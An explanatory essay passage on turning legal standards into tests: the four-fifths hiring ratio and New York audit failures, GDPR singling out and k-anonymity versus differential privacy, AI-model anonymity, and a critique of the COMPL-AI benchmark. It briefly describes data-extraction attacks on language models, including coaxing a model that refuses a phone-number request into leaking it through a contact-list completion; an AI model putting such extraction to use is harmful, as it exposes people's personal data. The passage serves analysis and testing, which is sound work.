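The audit leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, partly because of industry lobbying, according to research that Gerchick and colleagues cite. Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, so many audits give no ratio for Native Hawaiians or American Indians. Like the software metric, the audit keeps only the first step of the legal test, so the auditor does not have to establish whether the tool predicts job performance or whether a less discriminatory tool exists.

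Even for that step, the median is a poor substitute for a real decision. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio is 1. But the ten highest scorers could all be men, in which case an employer with ten interview slots would interview no women.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues sent 155 student investigators to look for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Each employer decides whether its software counts as an automated tool under the law, and outsiders cannot see how it decided, so a missing audit or notice does not prove that an employer broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". In the audits they collected, 96 per cent of the impact ratios were above 0.8, but these audits may not be representative, because an employer with bad results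 has a reason to decide that the law does not apply to it.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, spending hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published one, although nearly all of them use software to track applicants. Of the 116 audits, 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because one audit can contain a dozen or more ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53 per cent. All the low ratios involved race, or race and sex combined.

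The published figures are also unreliable. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues applied the formula above and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, which assumes that every unknown applicant belongs to the same group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants resemble the known ones in sex and race, the share was 28 per cent.

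More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the law requires. One audit used scores from a random number generator instead of real applicants' scores. Others pooled data from several employers, so the employer that published the audit may have contributed few or none of its applicants. One auditor awarded a "pass" even where the sex or race of most applicants was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anybody.

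The city has done little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforces the law. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 possible cases at the same companies. The city relied mainly on complaints, but applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they haven't been told about.

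Supporters of the law can reply that a crude ratio at least gets disparities published. Before 2023, a rejected applicant had almost no way to find out how a hiring tool treated different groups. Now there are 116 audits, and more than half contain a figure that would once have prompted federal investigators to look further. A ratio is also easy to compute and easy for a journalist to understand. If the law had required a full study of whether each tool is job-related, there might have been even fewer audits.

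This is a good defence of the ratio, but not of the law as it stands. If an audit gives the number of applicants and selections in each group, readers can run their own significance tests, and the ratio's simplicity does little harm. The law fails mainly because employers decide whether it covers them, and because an audit need not describe the employer that publishes it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register, a standard format and a wider set of protected groups, all of which would work with the same ratio.

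### The EU's contextual test

EU law against indirect discrimination resembles American disparate impact law but has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. A neutral-looking practice is unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) finds that judges at the Court of Justice and in national courts decide case by case whom to compare, how large a gap is too large and what evidence to accept, an approach the paper calls "contextual equality".

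The *Seymour-Smith* case shows how courts can assess a disparity without a fixed threshold. In 1985 the British government required employees to have worked for an employer for two years before they could claim unfair dismissal. At the time, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met this condition, a ratio of 0.89, which would pass the four-fifths rule. In 1999 the Court of Justice doubted that these figures alone were enough to show apparent discrimination, but said that a smaller gap might be if it persisted over a long period. The House of Lords later held that the gap was large enough to need justifying, and accepted the government's justification. If the four-fifths rule had decided the case, the government would not have had to justify the requirement.

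Developers cannot find out in advance what gap a court will accept. Software also makes discrimination harder for claimants to notice, because people often notice it by seeing how an employer treats others, and someone rejected by software sees only their own rejection. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell therefore propose that companies routinely produce a statistic called "conditional demographic disparity". It compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the successful ones, among applicants who are alike in some relevant respect.

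Suppose that a company is filling two kinds of job:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's share of those selected | Women's share of those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 20% | 20% |
| Office | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Both together | 42 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 30% | 59% |

Across both kinds of job, the company selects 42 per cent of men and 18 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.43. But within each kind, it selects men and women at the same rate. The overall gap arises because most women applied for the office jobs, which were harder to get.

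Whether this clears the company depends on why the women applied where they did. If its recruiters steered women towards office work, separating the two jobs hides the discrimination. If the company instead separated applicants by unbroken years of employment, it could hide a disadvantage for mothers in the same way. Somebody has to decide which differences are legitimate, because the statistic cannot show this. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell accept this, and offer their measure as common evidence for judges to start from. They set no threshold, which leaves the judgement to the court but gives a developer less certainty than a threshold of 0.8 seems to offer.

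### The Justice Department's attack on the Guidelines

In the United States, the dispute is now about whether the law should address unequal results at all. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June, concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of likely intent, which pushes employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits. The opinion treats disparate impact as only a means of exposing practices that are probably intentional discrimination.

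The opinion changes all three steps. Applicants must prove that the particular practice caused the disparity. The employer then needs only a rational business purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise. In every case, applicants must also identify an alternative that works equally well, which the statute requires only when the employer has proved necessity.

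The opinion does not discuss the four-fifths ratio. Its main target is the validation study that a low ratio triggers. The Guidelines list between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation for such a study, depending on its type, and small employers can hardly produce them without consultants.

The concern about pressure on employers also has some basis. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates did better, and the Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination. Raghavan and Kim describe similar behaviour in software companies that adjust a model until its numbers are acceptable. Raghavan and Kim would respond by examining such models more thoroughly, whereas the Office of Legal Counsel would remove most of the reason to examine them.

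The opinion is weakest on "business necessity", which it takes to include whatever is convenient or helpful. Congress chose a stronger word, "necessity", and under the opinion's reading Duke Power could probably have kept its diploma requirement, since an employer can nearly always give a plausible reason for wanting educated staff. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) takes the opposite view. Burrows, a former EEOC chair, argues that the Civil Rights Act applies the same test to any screening device, whether a written exam or an algorithm: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

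The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts, and Title VII itself has not changed, so rejected applicants can still bring disparate impact claims. The current EEOC chair, Andrea Lucas, welcomed the opinion in the Justice Department's announcement. The law firm Seyfarth reports that she later cited it and said the commission expected to address the Guidelines in a future proposal. By early December 2026, a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

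### What 0.8 means without the Guidelines

If the Guidelines were rescinded, the ratio would still describe a difference between groups, and an applicant could still offer it to a court as evidence for the first step. New York's auditors would still have to compute it, because the city's own rules require the calculation.

The 0.8 threshold has no special statistical meaning. It mattered because federal agencies had announced that they would generally look more closely at employers whose ratios fell below it. If they stop doing so, a company that advertises a tool as "compliant with the four-fifths rule" is claiming to comply with a policy that no longer exists. This would be an unusual kind of drift, since the test would remain in use after its legal source was gone. Toolkits and auditors' dashboards will probably go on using 0.8 for years, because withdrawing a guideline doesn't change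 the software built on it.

Some of the categories are also losing their federal source. Local Law 144 takes its list of sexes and racial groups from the form on which large employers report workforce data to the EEOC each year. ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) reports that the Trump administration moved to abolish this 60-year-old reporting duty in July. The commission voted 2–1 to end it on 8 December, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The city can keep the old list or write its own, but it can no longer rely on the federal government to update it.

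Adjusting a hiring tool to raise the ratio could create legal risk for the company that builds it. The Office of Legal Counsel regards a neutral-looking change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Many developers consider it good practice for a company to remove data from a model to raise its ratio for Black applicants from, say, 0.7 to 0.8. If the courts adopt the Office's view, the company's records of that change could become evidence against it.

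## Personal data: when has a person been singled out?

The four-fifths rule was a rough compromise. Two computer scientists were much more careful in translating the phrase "singling out" from EU data protection law. They defined it mathematically and proved which techniques satisfy the definition. The phrase helps determine whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies.

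The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It doesn't cover anonymous data, so a company that anonymises its customer records can sell or publish them without following it. Recital 26, one of the explanatory remarks that accompany the law, says that deciding whether someone is identifiable should take account of all the means "reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out", but it doesn't define singling out.

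Deleting names from a dataset is not enough to prevent people from being singled out. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014) describes a dataset of the movements of 1.5 million people over 15 months, with codes in place of names. Four known locations were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. The Working Party, which represented the EU's data protection authorities until 2018, defined singling out as isolating the records that identify an individual. It also named the risks of linkability, which is the ability to connect two records about the same person or group, and inference, which is the ability to deduce, with significant probability, a fact about someone from other facts.

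### Guessing without any data

Cohen and Nissim's *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (2019) starts from the idea that an attacker isolates a person by finding a description that fits exactly one record in the dataset. The description can be any yes-or-no condition and need not include a name. An intuitive test would call a data release safe if nobody could use it to find such a description.

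No release can meet that requirement. Suppose that a dataset contains 365 people with random birthdays and its owner publishes nothing. An attacker guesses "born on 15 March". The chance that exactly one person fits is:

365 × (1/365) × (364/365)^364 ≈ 37%

An attacker can try to isolate one person in a group of 365 by picking a birthday, without learning anything from the released data. Each person has a 1 in 365 chance of having that birthday, and the attacker succeeds if exactly one person does. This happens more than a third of the time, so isolating someone does not prove that a release was at fault.

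Accepting any release that keeps attackers' success rate at or below 37 per cent would not work either, because an owner who published somebody's complete record 20 per cent of the time would pass. Cohen and Nissim also imagine an attacker who isolates someone 10 per cent of the time with descriptions like "born on 15 March, vegan, speaks Dutch and is a concert pianist". That is well below 37 per cent but far more alarming, because hardly anyone fits such a description by chance.

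They therefore compare the attacker with someone who guesses equally specific descriptions blindly. If a random member of the population fits a description with probability *w*, and the dataset has *n* people, a blind guess isolates someone with probability:

*n* × *w* × (1 − *w*)^(*n* − 1)

For 365 people, this gives:

| Share of the population that fits | Chance that exactly one of the 365 fits |
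|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | Practically zero, because about 30 people fit |
| 1 in 365 | 37% |
| 1 in 36,500 | 1% |
| 1 in 3.65 million | 0.01% |

The definition focuses on descriptions so improbable that blind guessing almost never works. Such a description probably fits only one person in the whole population, as well as in the dataset. A release is secure if no attacker who sees it can isolate someone with such a description noticeably more often than a blind guesser. An advantage is too small to count as noticeable if it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*n* as the dataset size *n* grows.

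### Hiding in a group

One popular way to anonymise a table is to make people look alike. A table is *k*-anonymous if every record is identical to at least *k* − 1 others. The owner does this by deleting details or making them vaguer. For example, a woman born in 1972 with the postcode 91015 might become a woman born between 1970 and 1975 with a postcode between 91010 and 91019.

Cohen and Nissim prove that such tables typically fail their test. Suppose that a hospital publishes a table of 1,000 patients in groups of five, and that one group's description is so detailed that only one person in a million fits it. The attacker adds a condition that the table does not mention and that a fifth of people meet, such as having a birthday within a particular 73 days. The chance that exactly one of the five patients fits is:

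5 × (1/5) × (4/5)^4 ≈ 41%

The combined description fits one person in five million. Without the table, an attacker guessing an equally specific description would isolate one of the 1,000 patients only 0.02 per cent of the time, so the table makes success about 2,000 times as likely. With larger groups, the attacker's 41 per cent success rate falls towards 37 per cent but never below it. Larger groups therefore protect patients only if the groups' descriptions also fit a much larger share of the population.

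The theorem does not show that every *k*-anonymous table is vulnerable. If the hospital published only each patient's sex and decade of birth, every description would fit millions of people and the attack would fail. Cohen and Nissim expect most real tables to be vulnerable because data owners try to keep as much detail as possible. Some methods are even riskier. For example, if the owner sorts the records and publishes each group as a range from its first record to its last, both ends of the range are real records, and the attacker can always isolate them.

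### Adding noise

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces the results. The owner adds random noise, so a hospital with 130 diabetic patients might publish 128 or 133. The procedure is differentially private if changing any one person's record barely changes the probability of any result:

Pr(result) ≤ e^ε × Pr(same result with one record changed)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, changing one patient's record can make any result at most about 11 per cent more likely. A common variant allows the probability to rise by a further tiny amount, δ (delta).

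Cohen and Nissim prove that differential privacy prevents singling out in their sense, provided that ε stays bounded and δ is negligible. Their proof relies on a connection with overfitting, in which a pattern fits a sample much better than the population it came from. A very rare description that fits one of 1,000 patients overfits in this way, and a result that hardly depends on any single record gives the attacker little help in finding such a description. In the hospital example, an ε of 1 multiplies the blind guesser's chance by at most about 2.7, from 0.02 per cent to about 0.05 per cent.

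With an ε of 10, however, the multiplier is about 22,000. The limit on the attacker's success is then above 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing, although the hospital could still truthfully call its procedure differentially private. Neither the theorem nor the GDPR specifies an acceptable ε, so somebody has to choose one.

### The disagreement with the 2014 guidance

The Working Party had rated the same techniques five years earlier. On singling out, it was more confident about *k*-anonymity:

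| | Is singling out still a risk? | Linkability? | Inference? | Cohen and Nissim on singling out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k*-anonymity | No | Yes | Yes | Typically still possible |
| Differential privacy | May not | May not | May not | Prevented, if ε is small |

The disagreement is only about singling out, since the Working Party preferred differential privacy on the other two risks. The Working Party reasoned that if *k* people share the same attributes in the published table, nobody can pick out one of them. Cohen and Nissim ask whether the published table helps an attacker pick out a record in the original data. Their question seems closer to the purpose of the law, and it can also be asked of statistics, which have no rows to compare.

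A regulator could still object that the attacker in the hospital example has not identified anybody, since the attacker doesn't know whether the guess worked and "born within these 73 days" is an odd way to identify a person. Cohen and Nissim claim only that isolation can be a step towards linking a record to other sources or treating someone differently, not that it is always harmful in itself. They also point out that the Working Party gave no mathematical analysis for its ratings. The objection may show that their definition is stricter than the law, but it does not justify an unqualified "No" for a technique that can publish real records as the ends of its ranges.

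The Working Party was right to worry about repeated queries. Suppose the hospital publishes exact counts, and one reveals that only one patient was born on 15 March. It then publishes how many patients born on 15 March smoke, how many drive, and so on. Each count is 0 or 1, so it reveals a fact about that patient. Twenty such facts, each true of half the population and unrelated to the others, give a description that fits about one person in a million. Yet each count passes Cohen and Nissim's test on its own, and a modified version of the attack works even if the hospital hides small counts.

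Differential privacy holds up better over repeated releases, because their ε values simply add up. Cohen and Nissim therefore recommend using their own test to rule techniques out, but they do not think passing it is enough to approve one.

### What the definition gains and leaves out

The main gain is that a mathematician can now disprove a legal claim. If a company says its method always makes data anonymous, and the method fails even against Cohen and Nissim's limited attacker, the claim is false. The positive result is also unusually strong, because it covers attackers with unlimited computing power, including those using methods nobody has invented yet. The small-parts cylinder for toys, by contrast, let through a nail that its designers had not considered.

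But the definition omits two of the three risks in the guidance. The Working Party illustrates inference with a table of five men, in which both men born in 1964 had a heart attack. Anyone who knows that a neighbour born that year is in the table learns his diagnosis without isolating his record. Cohen and Nissim's attacker knows the statistics of the population but nothing about the particular people in the dataset, whereas a real attacker may be a colleague or former husband of someone in it. Their model also treats records as independent, which is wrong for members of the same family.

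The definition is stricter than the law about effort, because the law counts only the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. It also loses context, because it ignores who receives the data and why. *k*-anonymity still fails despite these differences, since the attack on it takes little effort. But because of them, a company could pass the test and still hold personal data.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party, published a draft update of the guidance in July 2026. McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* reports that the draft keeps the three criteria but renames the first "No Record Isolation". Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that a record is isolated if someone can distinguish it precisely enough to treat that individual differently. This ties isolation to a possible harm, which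 the mathematical version does not. Data that meets all three criteria "can be presumed anonymous", but SKW Schwarz (2026) notes that data may meet them to varying degrees and that anonymity depends on the overall assessment. The EDPB has therefore kept a legal standard rather than adopting a mathematical one.

### When is an AI model anonymous?

An AI model normally contains no records to isolate, only parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. But it may still reproduce details from its training data. In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether models trained on personal data are always anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers no and says that authorities must decide case by case.

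The EDPB counts a model as anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person whose data went into training. These are the likelihood that somebody could extract the person's data directly from the model, and the likelihood that a query would produce it, whether or not the user intended this. The EDPB says authorities should consider the cost and time an attack would take, the available technology, and who has access to the model, but it gives no number for "insignificant".

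Developers have a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous. If a developer unlawfully trained a model on personal data but can show that the model is anonymous and that running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the unlawful training should not affect its later use.

The developer can support the claim with an extraction test. The developer takes passages from the training data that contain personal details, gives the model the beginning of each, and counts how often it supplies the rest. The COMPL-AI tests in the next section check for email addresses. Membership inference tests instead check whether the model's responses reveal that a particular record was in the training data.

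If a test recovers real people's details by means that others could reasonably use, the model is not anonymous. A test that recovers nothing is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried, as the EDPB acknowledges. For example, a model that refuses a direct request for somebody's phone number might still supply it when asked to complete a contact list.

Even for the attacks tried, a model that leaks nothing in testing may still leak in use. If *N* randomly chosen prompts produce no leak, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*N*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. After 10,000 prompts without a leak, this upper limit is 0.03 per cent. At that rate, a service that answers 100 million prompts a day could leak personal data 30,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones, whereas an attacker would search for prompts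 that cause leaks.

The EDPB's criterion applies to each individual, and an average is weak evidence about any one of them. Suppose a model has memorised one woman's address because it appeared on hundreds of web pages. If the developer tests 10,000 people chosen at random from the 100 million in the training data, the chance that she is among them is 1 in 10,000. A filter that blocks addresses in the model's answers would improve the test result, but her address would still be in the parameters. The EDPB therefore wants authorities to consider what someone with direct access to the model could extract.

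Training with differential privacy, which the EDPB lists among the useful safeguards, limits what any attack can achieve, including unknown ones. However, Cohen and Nissim's proof assumes at most one record per person. If each document counts as a record and a person appears in ten of them, an ε of 1 becomes 10 for that person, which guarantees almost no protection.

The EDPB treats no single test or safeguard as conclusive. If the developer's documents do not convince an authority that the model is anonymous, the authority can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, whereas under toy law it falls on whoever doubts a harmonised standard.

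### The same data, personal for one holder and not for another

The legal concept of personal data has meanwhile changed. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the people who wrote them. According to Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB*, the General Court partly annulled that finding because the EDPS had not considered whether Deloitte itself could identify anyone.

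On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment, according to the press release on the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The Court of Justice held that personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who express them, and that the SRB's duty to inform those people applied when it collected their comments. But it also held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for the recipient, as noted in Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025). The same file could therefore be personal data for the SRB but not for Deloitte.

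In 2014 the Working Party took a stricter view, holding that if a company kept its raw data on individual journeys, the journey records it shared were still personal data for everyone who received them, even without names. It was cautious about differential privacy partly for the same reason, because the owner keeps the original data. The ruling weakens that argument, so the 2014 ratings are now an example of drift.

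The EDPB's 2026 draft follows the Court. According to Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026), the risk of identification need not be zero. The risk may be insignificant because identification would take disproportionate effort or because a law prohibits it, though a contractual ban carries less weight. Two companies with identical data and computers could therefore get different answers because a statute binds only one of them, and measuring the data would not reveal this difference.

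Lawmakers are also reconsidering the GDPR's definition of personal data, which became a point of dispute after the European Commission proposed amendments to the regulation in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council wants to keep the existing definition and add wording on pseudonymisation. It still has to negotiate with the European Parliament. If the Council prevails, the courts and the EDPB will continue to decide what "identifiable" means.

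A fixed test can only partly capture a concept like this. Differential privacy with a small ε protects against every recipient, so nobody has to find out who the recipient is or what else they know. But this makes the test over-inclusive. Deloitte needed to read the comments, which no procedure that hides each person's contribution could have delivered intact. Yet under the Court's ruling, such data need not be personal for the recipient.

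A test designed around one recipient would track the law more closely, but somebody would have to repeat it whenever the data changed hands or the recipient learned something new. The results would not transfer easily either. In May 2026 the EDPB commented on the Commission's plan for anonymising the search data that Google must share with rival search engines, and warned that the same measures might not be sufficient in other cases (Talus, 2026). Genetic data is harder still because a relative's DNA can help to identify someone in a dataset even if no relative ever receives the dataset, as Chatzitheodorou (2026) points out in *It's all 'relative'*.

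The EDPB accepts that an authority might reach different conclusions about an AI model that anyone can obtain and one that only a company's employees can use. When a developer publishes a model for download, anyone could attack it with any method and any other data, so the relative concept requires nearly as much as a test against all attackers. For an internal model it can require much less, but a realistic test would still have to cover what the employees can look up elsewhere and whether the model might leak.

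## COMPL-AI and LARA: two attempts to test language models against EU law

Leaking personal data is only one way a language model can cause legal trouble, and two projects have tried to test models against EU law more broadly. COMPL-AI (2024) starts from benchmarks that computer scientists already used and matches them to the EU AI Act. LARA (2026) starts from ten legal duties and builds situations in which an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email, has to breach one of them to finish its task.

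### From six principles to a list of benchmarks

ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI in October 2024, when no harmonised standard for the Act existed. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) starts from six ethical principles in Recital 27 of the Act, such as transparency and non-discrimination. It links each principle to related provisions of the Act, restates those provisions as technical requirements in the vocabulary of machine learning research, and then selects existing benchmarks for each requirement. The list of requirements combines duties for high-risk systems with duties for general-purpose models, because a company may build a high-risk system on top of a general-purpose model.

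Most of the legal interpretation happens in the middle step. A duty gets a test if researchers already study something that sounds like it. The table pairs some of the Act's words with the tests and gives the range of scores for the 12 models the team examined. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Words in the Act | Test | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that humans can "appropriately" control and oversee | None | – |
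| "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" | Exam questions with typos or dialect, and checks for contradictions | 0.53–0.90 |
| "enable deployers to interpret the system's output" | Whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy | 0.61–0.98 |
| "a policy to comply with Union copyright law" | Whether the model completes passages from books | 0.98–1.00 |
| People "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system" | 74 yes/no questions | 0.36–1.00 |
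| Output "marked in a machine-readable format" | Whether the text carries a watermark | 0 for all |
| Avoiding "unfair biases" | BBQ and two other bias benchmarks | 0.65–0.86 |
| Avoiding "discriminatory impacts" | Guesses about income, and film recommendations | 0.37–0.63 |
| "information that is relevant to explain its output" | None | – |

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, 0.84, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 0.82. Two small open models, Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B, came last with 0.72. All 12 models are now several generations old, so the scores matter mainly as an illustration of the method.

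The overall score is a simple average across the principles. Guldimann and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the Act does not rank its requirements. But a company cannot make up for breaking one law by obeying another especially well. The privacy and data governance tests also raise the average. They detected almost nothing, and every model scored at least 0.99. Without that principle, GPT-4 Turbo's overall score falls to 0.80 and Llama 2-7B's to 0.65.

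Guldimann and colleagues concluded that none of the 12 models complied with the Act, mainly because the developers had published too little about their training data to meet its documentation requirements. The researchers could see this without a benchmark. The documentation requirements did not yet apply in 2024.

### "Interpret the output" becomes calibration error

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. Guldimann and colleagues classify this requirement as interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its answers. They found that interpretability methods did not yet work well enough on large models, so they measured calibration instead. In one benchmark, the model answers trivia questions and then judges whether each answer was right. In the other, the model must identify films from emoji descriptions, and the tester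 records the probability the model gives each title.

Both use the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence, and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose that a model answers 100 questions. It is 90 per cent confident in 60 of its answers, but only 45 of those (75 per cent) are right. It is 60 per cent confident in the other 40, of which 24 (60 per cent) are right. The error is:

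0.6 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.09

Calibration helps someone decide how far to trust an answer, but interpreting the answer takes more information. A bank clerk who reads that an applicant has a 70 per cent risk of default needs to know what period the figure covers, which facts it depends on, and whether any of those facts was mistyped. A perfectly calibrated system may not provide any of this. Calibration also does not guarantee that confidence scores are useful. A model that is right half the time and reports 50 per cent confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero, but its scores do not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

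Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that calibration covers only part of a broad requirement, but readers can easily overlook the substitution because the results table labels the score "Interpretability".

### A policy and a notice

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy that respects authors' and publishers' opt-outs from data mining. COMPL-AI tests the model instead of the policy, by running an extraction test on 1,000 passages from copyrighted books. A passage counts as memorised if the model completes it almost exactly, for example with fewer than five characters changed.

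A provider could ignore every opt-out and still score 1 if its model had memorised none of these passages, while a provider with an exemplary policy could score poorly because it had licensed the books and trained on them heavily. Whether models reproduce protected works is a legal question too, but it is separate from whether the provider has a policy, which a lawyer could check by reading the policy. Guldimann and colleagues also had to guess which books were in the training data. They consider this test and the one for email addresses largely ineffective for that reason.

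Article 50 requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. To test this, the team had ChatGPT write 74 questions, some straightforward and some misleading, such as one asking the model to verify its "human status". The right answer is always no, so a model that said no to everything would get full marks. Yi-34B, a Chinese open model, answered correctly 36 per cent of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo 59 per cent.

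Those low scores matter because a chatbot that says it is human can undo the effect of a notice. But the legal duty is to inform people without being asked. A clear label above the chat window could be enough, whatever the model says when asked. A model that answers truthfully but has a human name and photograph might deceive most customers, because few would think to ask.

The tests match the law much better where the Act describes a technical property. The Act requires providers to mark generated text so that software can detect it, and COMPL-AI looks for a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. All 12 models scored zero because none had one. This is also a rare case in which the researchers set a threshold. A watermark scores zero if its detector wrongly flags more than 1 per cent of human texts, since a student might be falsely accused of plagiarism. The reason is sensible,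 but the figure does not come from the Act.

### Discrimination without discrimination law

The fifth principle is to avoid "discriminatory impacts and unfair biases that are prohibited by Union or national law". The final words refer to existing discrimination law. COMPL-AI leaves that law out and instead uses two research concepts: bias, meaning stereotyped ideas about groups, and fairness, which concerns unequal results when a model makes decisions.

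BBQ, one of the three bias benchmarks, pairs each story that leaves the answer open with a second version that settles it. In one story, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of an explosion, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. In the second version, the Christian confesses, so a wrong answer may show that a stereotype can override evidence.

For the stories where the right answer is "unknown", the formula for BBQ's bias score is:

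bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers ÷ all answers other than "unknown" − 1)

If a model is asked 100 questions whose correct answer is "unknown", and it answers "unknown" 80 times, gives the stereotyped answer 15 times and the opposite answer five times, its bias score is 0.2 × (30/20 − 1) = 0.1. If its 20 mistakes were evenly divided, the score would be zero. Guldimann and colleagues write that they follow this method, but also that they treat every wrong answer as an instance of bias. Counting every wrong answer would give a score of 0.2 in both cases, so a model that reasons badly would appear biased even if its mistakes didn't favour the stereotype.

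The models scored between 0.88 and 0.98 on BBQ. Their results were very different on RedditBias, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the same insulting statement about different groups. Llama 2-7B scored 0.95 on BBQ and 0.33 on RedditBias. Averaging the two scores hides this disagreement. Desai and colleagues later found the same kind of disagreement between bias benchmarks on a larger scale.

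The fairness scores were among the lowest in the study, and INSAIT (2024) highlighted them when it announced the results. They come from two tests. In the first, the model guesses from a list of facts whether a person earns more than a certain amount, and the tester compares its guesses and errors for men and women. A model that gave everyone the same answer would score 1. Yi-34B and Mistral-7B both scored 1, but the team did not report accuracy on this task, so readers cannot tell whether these models gave everyone the same answer.

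In the second test, the model recommends 20 films by a given director, first to a user with no stated background and then to one who is, say, Muslim or elderly. The score is the number of films on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists share 10 films, the score is 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33. No model scored above 0.41, and one scored 0.02. The poor fairness results therefore come mostly from the film test. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.88 on income and 0.13 on films, which averages to 0.50. EU discrimination law is concerned with people who are worse off, and a different list of films is not necessarily worse.

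The sixth principle includes long-term effects on "the individual, society and democracy". COMPL-AI covers these with a form about energy use and two tests for toxic language. In one test, the tester asks for help with crimes such as identity theft and runs the reply through software that detects toxic wording. A polite reply with thorough instructions for identity theft could therefore score well. All 12 models scored at least 0.97, but this is weak evidence that they refused.

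### Duties without a test

Guldimann and colleagues found no requirement for models in the principle of human oversight, which they reason concerns society and the whole system. This is defensible in a benchmark for models, but it means the overall score covers only five of the six principles. For explanations of output, they found a requirement but no reliable way to measure it, because the reasons a model gives for an answer may not be the ones that produced it. They left the space blank and called for more research. The blank is probably more useful to a regulator than a calibration score would have been, because nobody can mistake it for a pass.

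The third duty without a test, corrigibility, may come from a misreading of Article 7, which lists what the European Commission must consider before it adds a new use of AI to the high-risk list. One factor is how far an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", meaning how easily its effects on people can be corrected or undone. If software wrongly stops somebody's benefits, the office can pay the money back, but if it contributes to sending a refugee back to a country where he is killed, that cannot be undone. The same provision adds that outcomes which harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily corrigible.

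In AI safety research, "corrigibility" means that a system lets its operators correct it or switch it off. Article 7 applies the word to outcomes, but Guldimann and colleagues treat it as a property that developers should build into their systems. They complain that it has no clear technical definition and warn that a system without enough of it may be classified as high-risk. They never say outright that they mean the safety researchers' concept, but applying the word to systems changes its meaning. Even if an operator could switch the asylum software off in a second, the refugee's death would still be irreversible. Article 7 also guides the Commission's decisions about whole areas of use and sets no requirement for individual providers.

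The misreading did not affect the scores, because the team had no corrigibility benchmark to use. If a popular one had existed in 2024, COMPL-AI might well include it today and so measure something that Article 7 does not mention.

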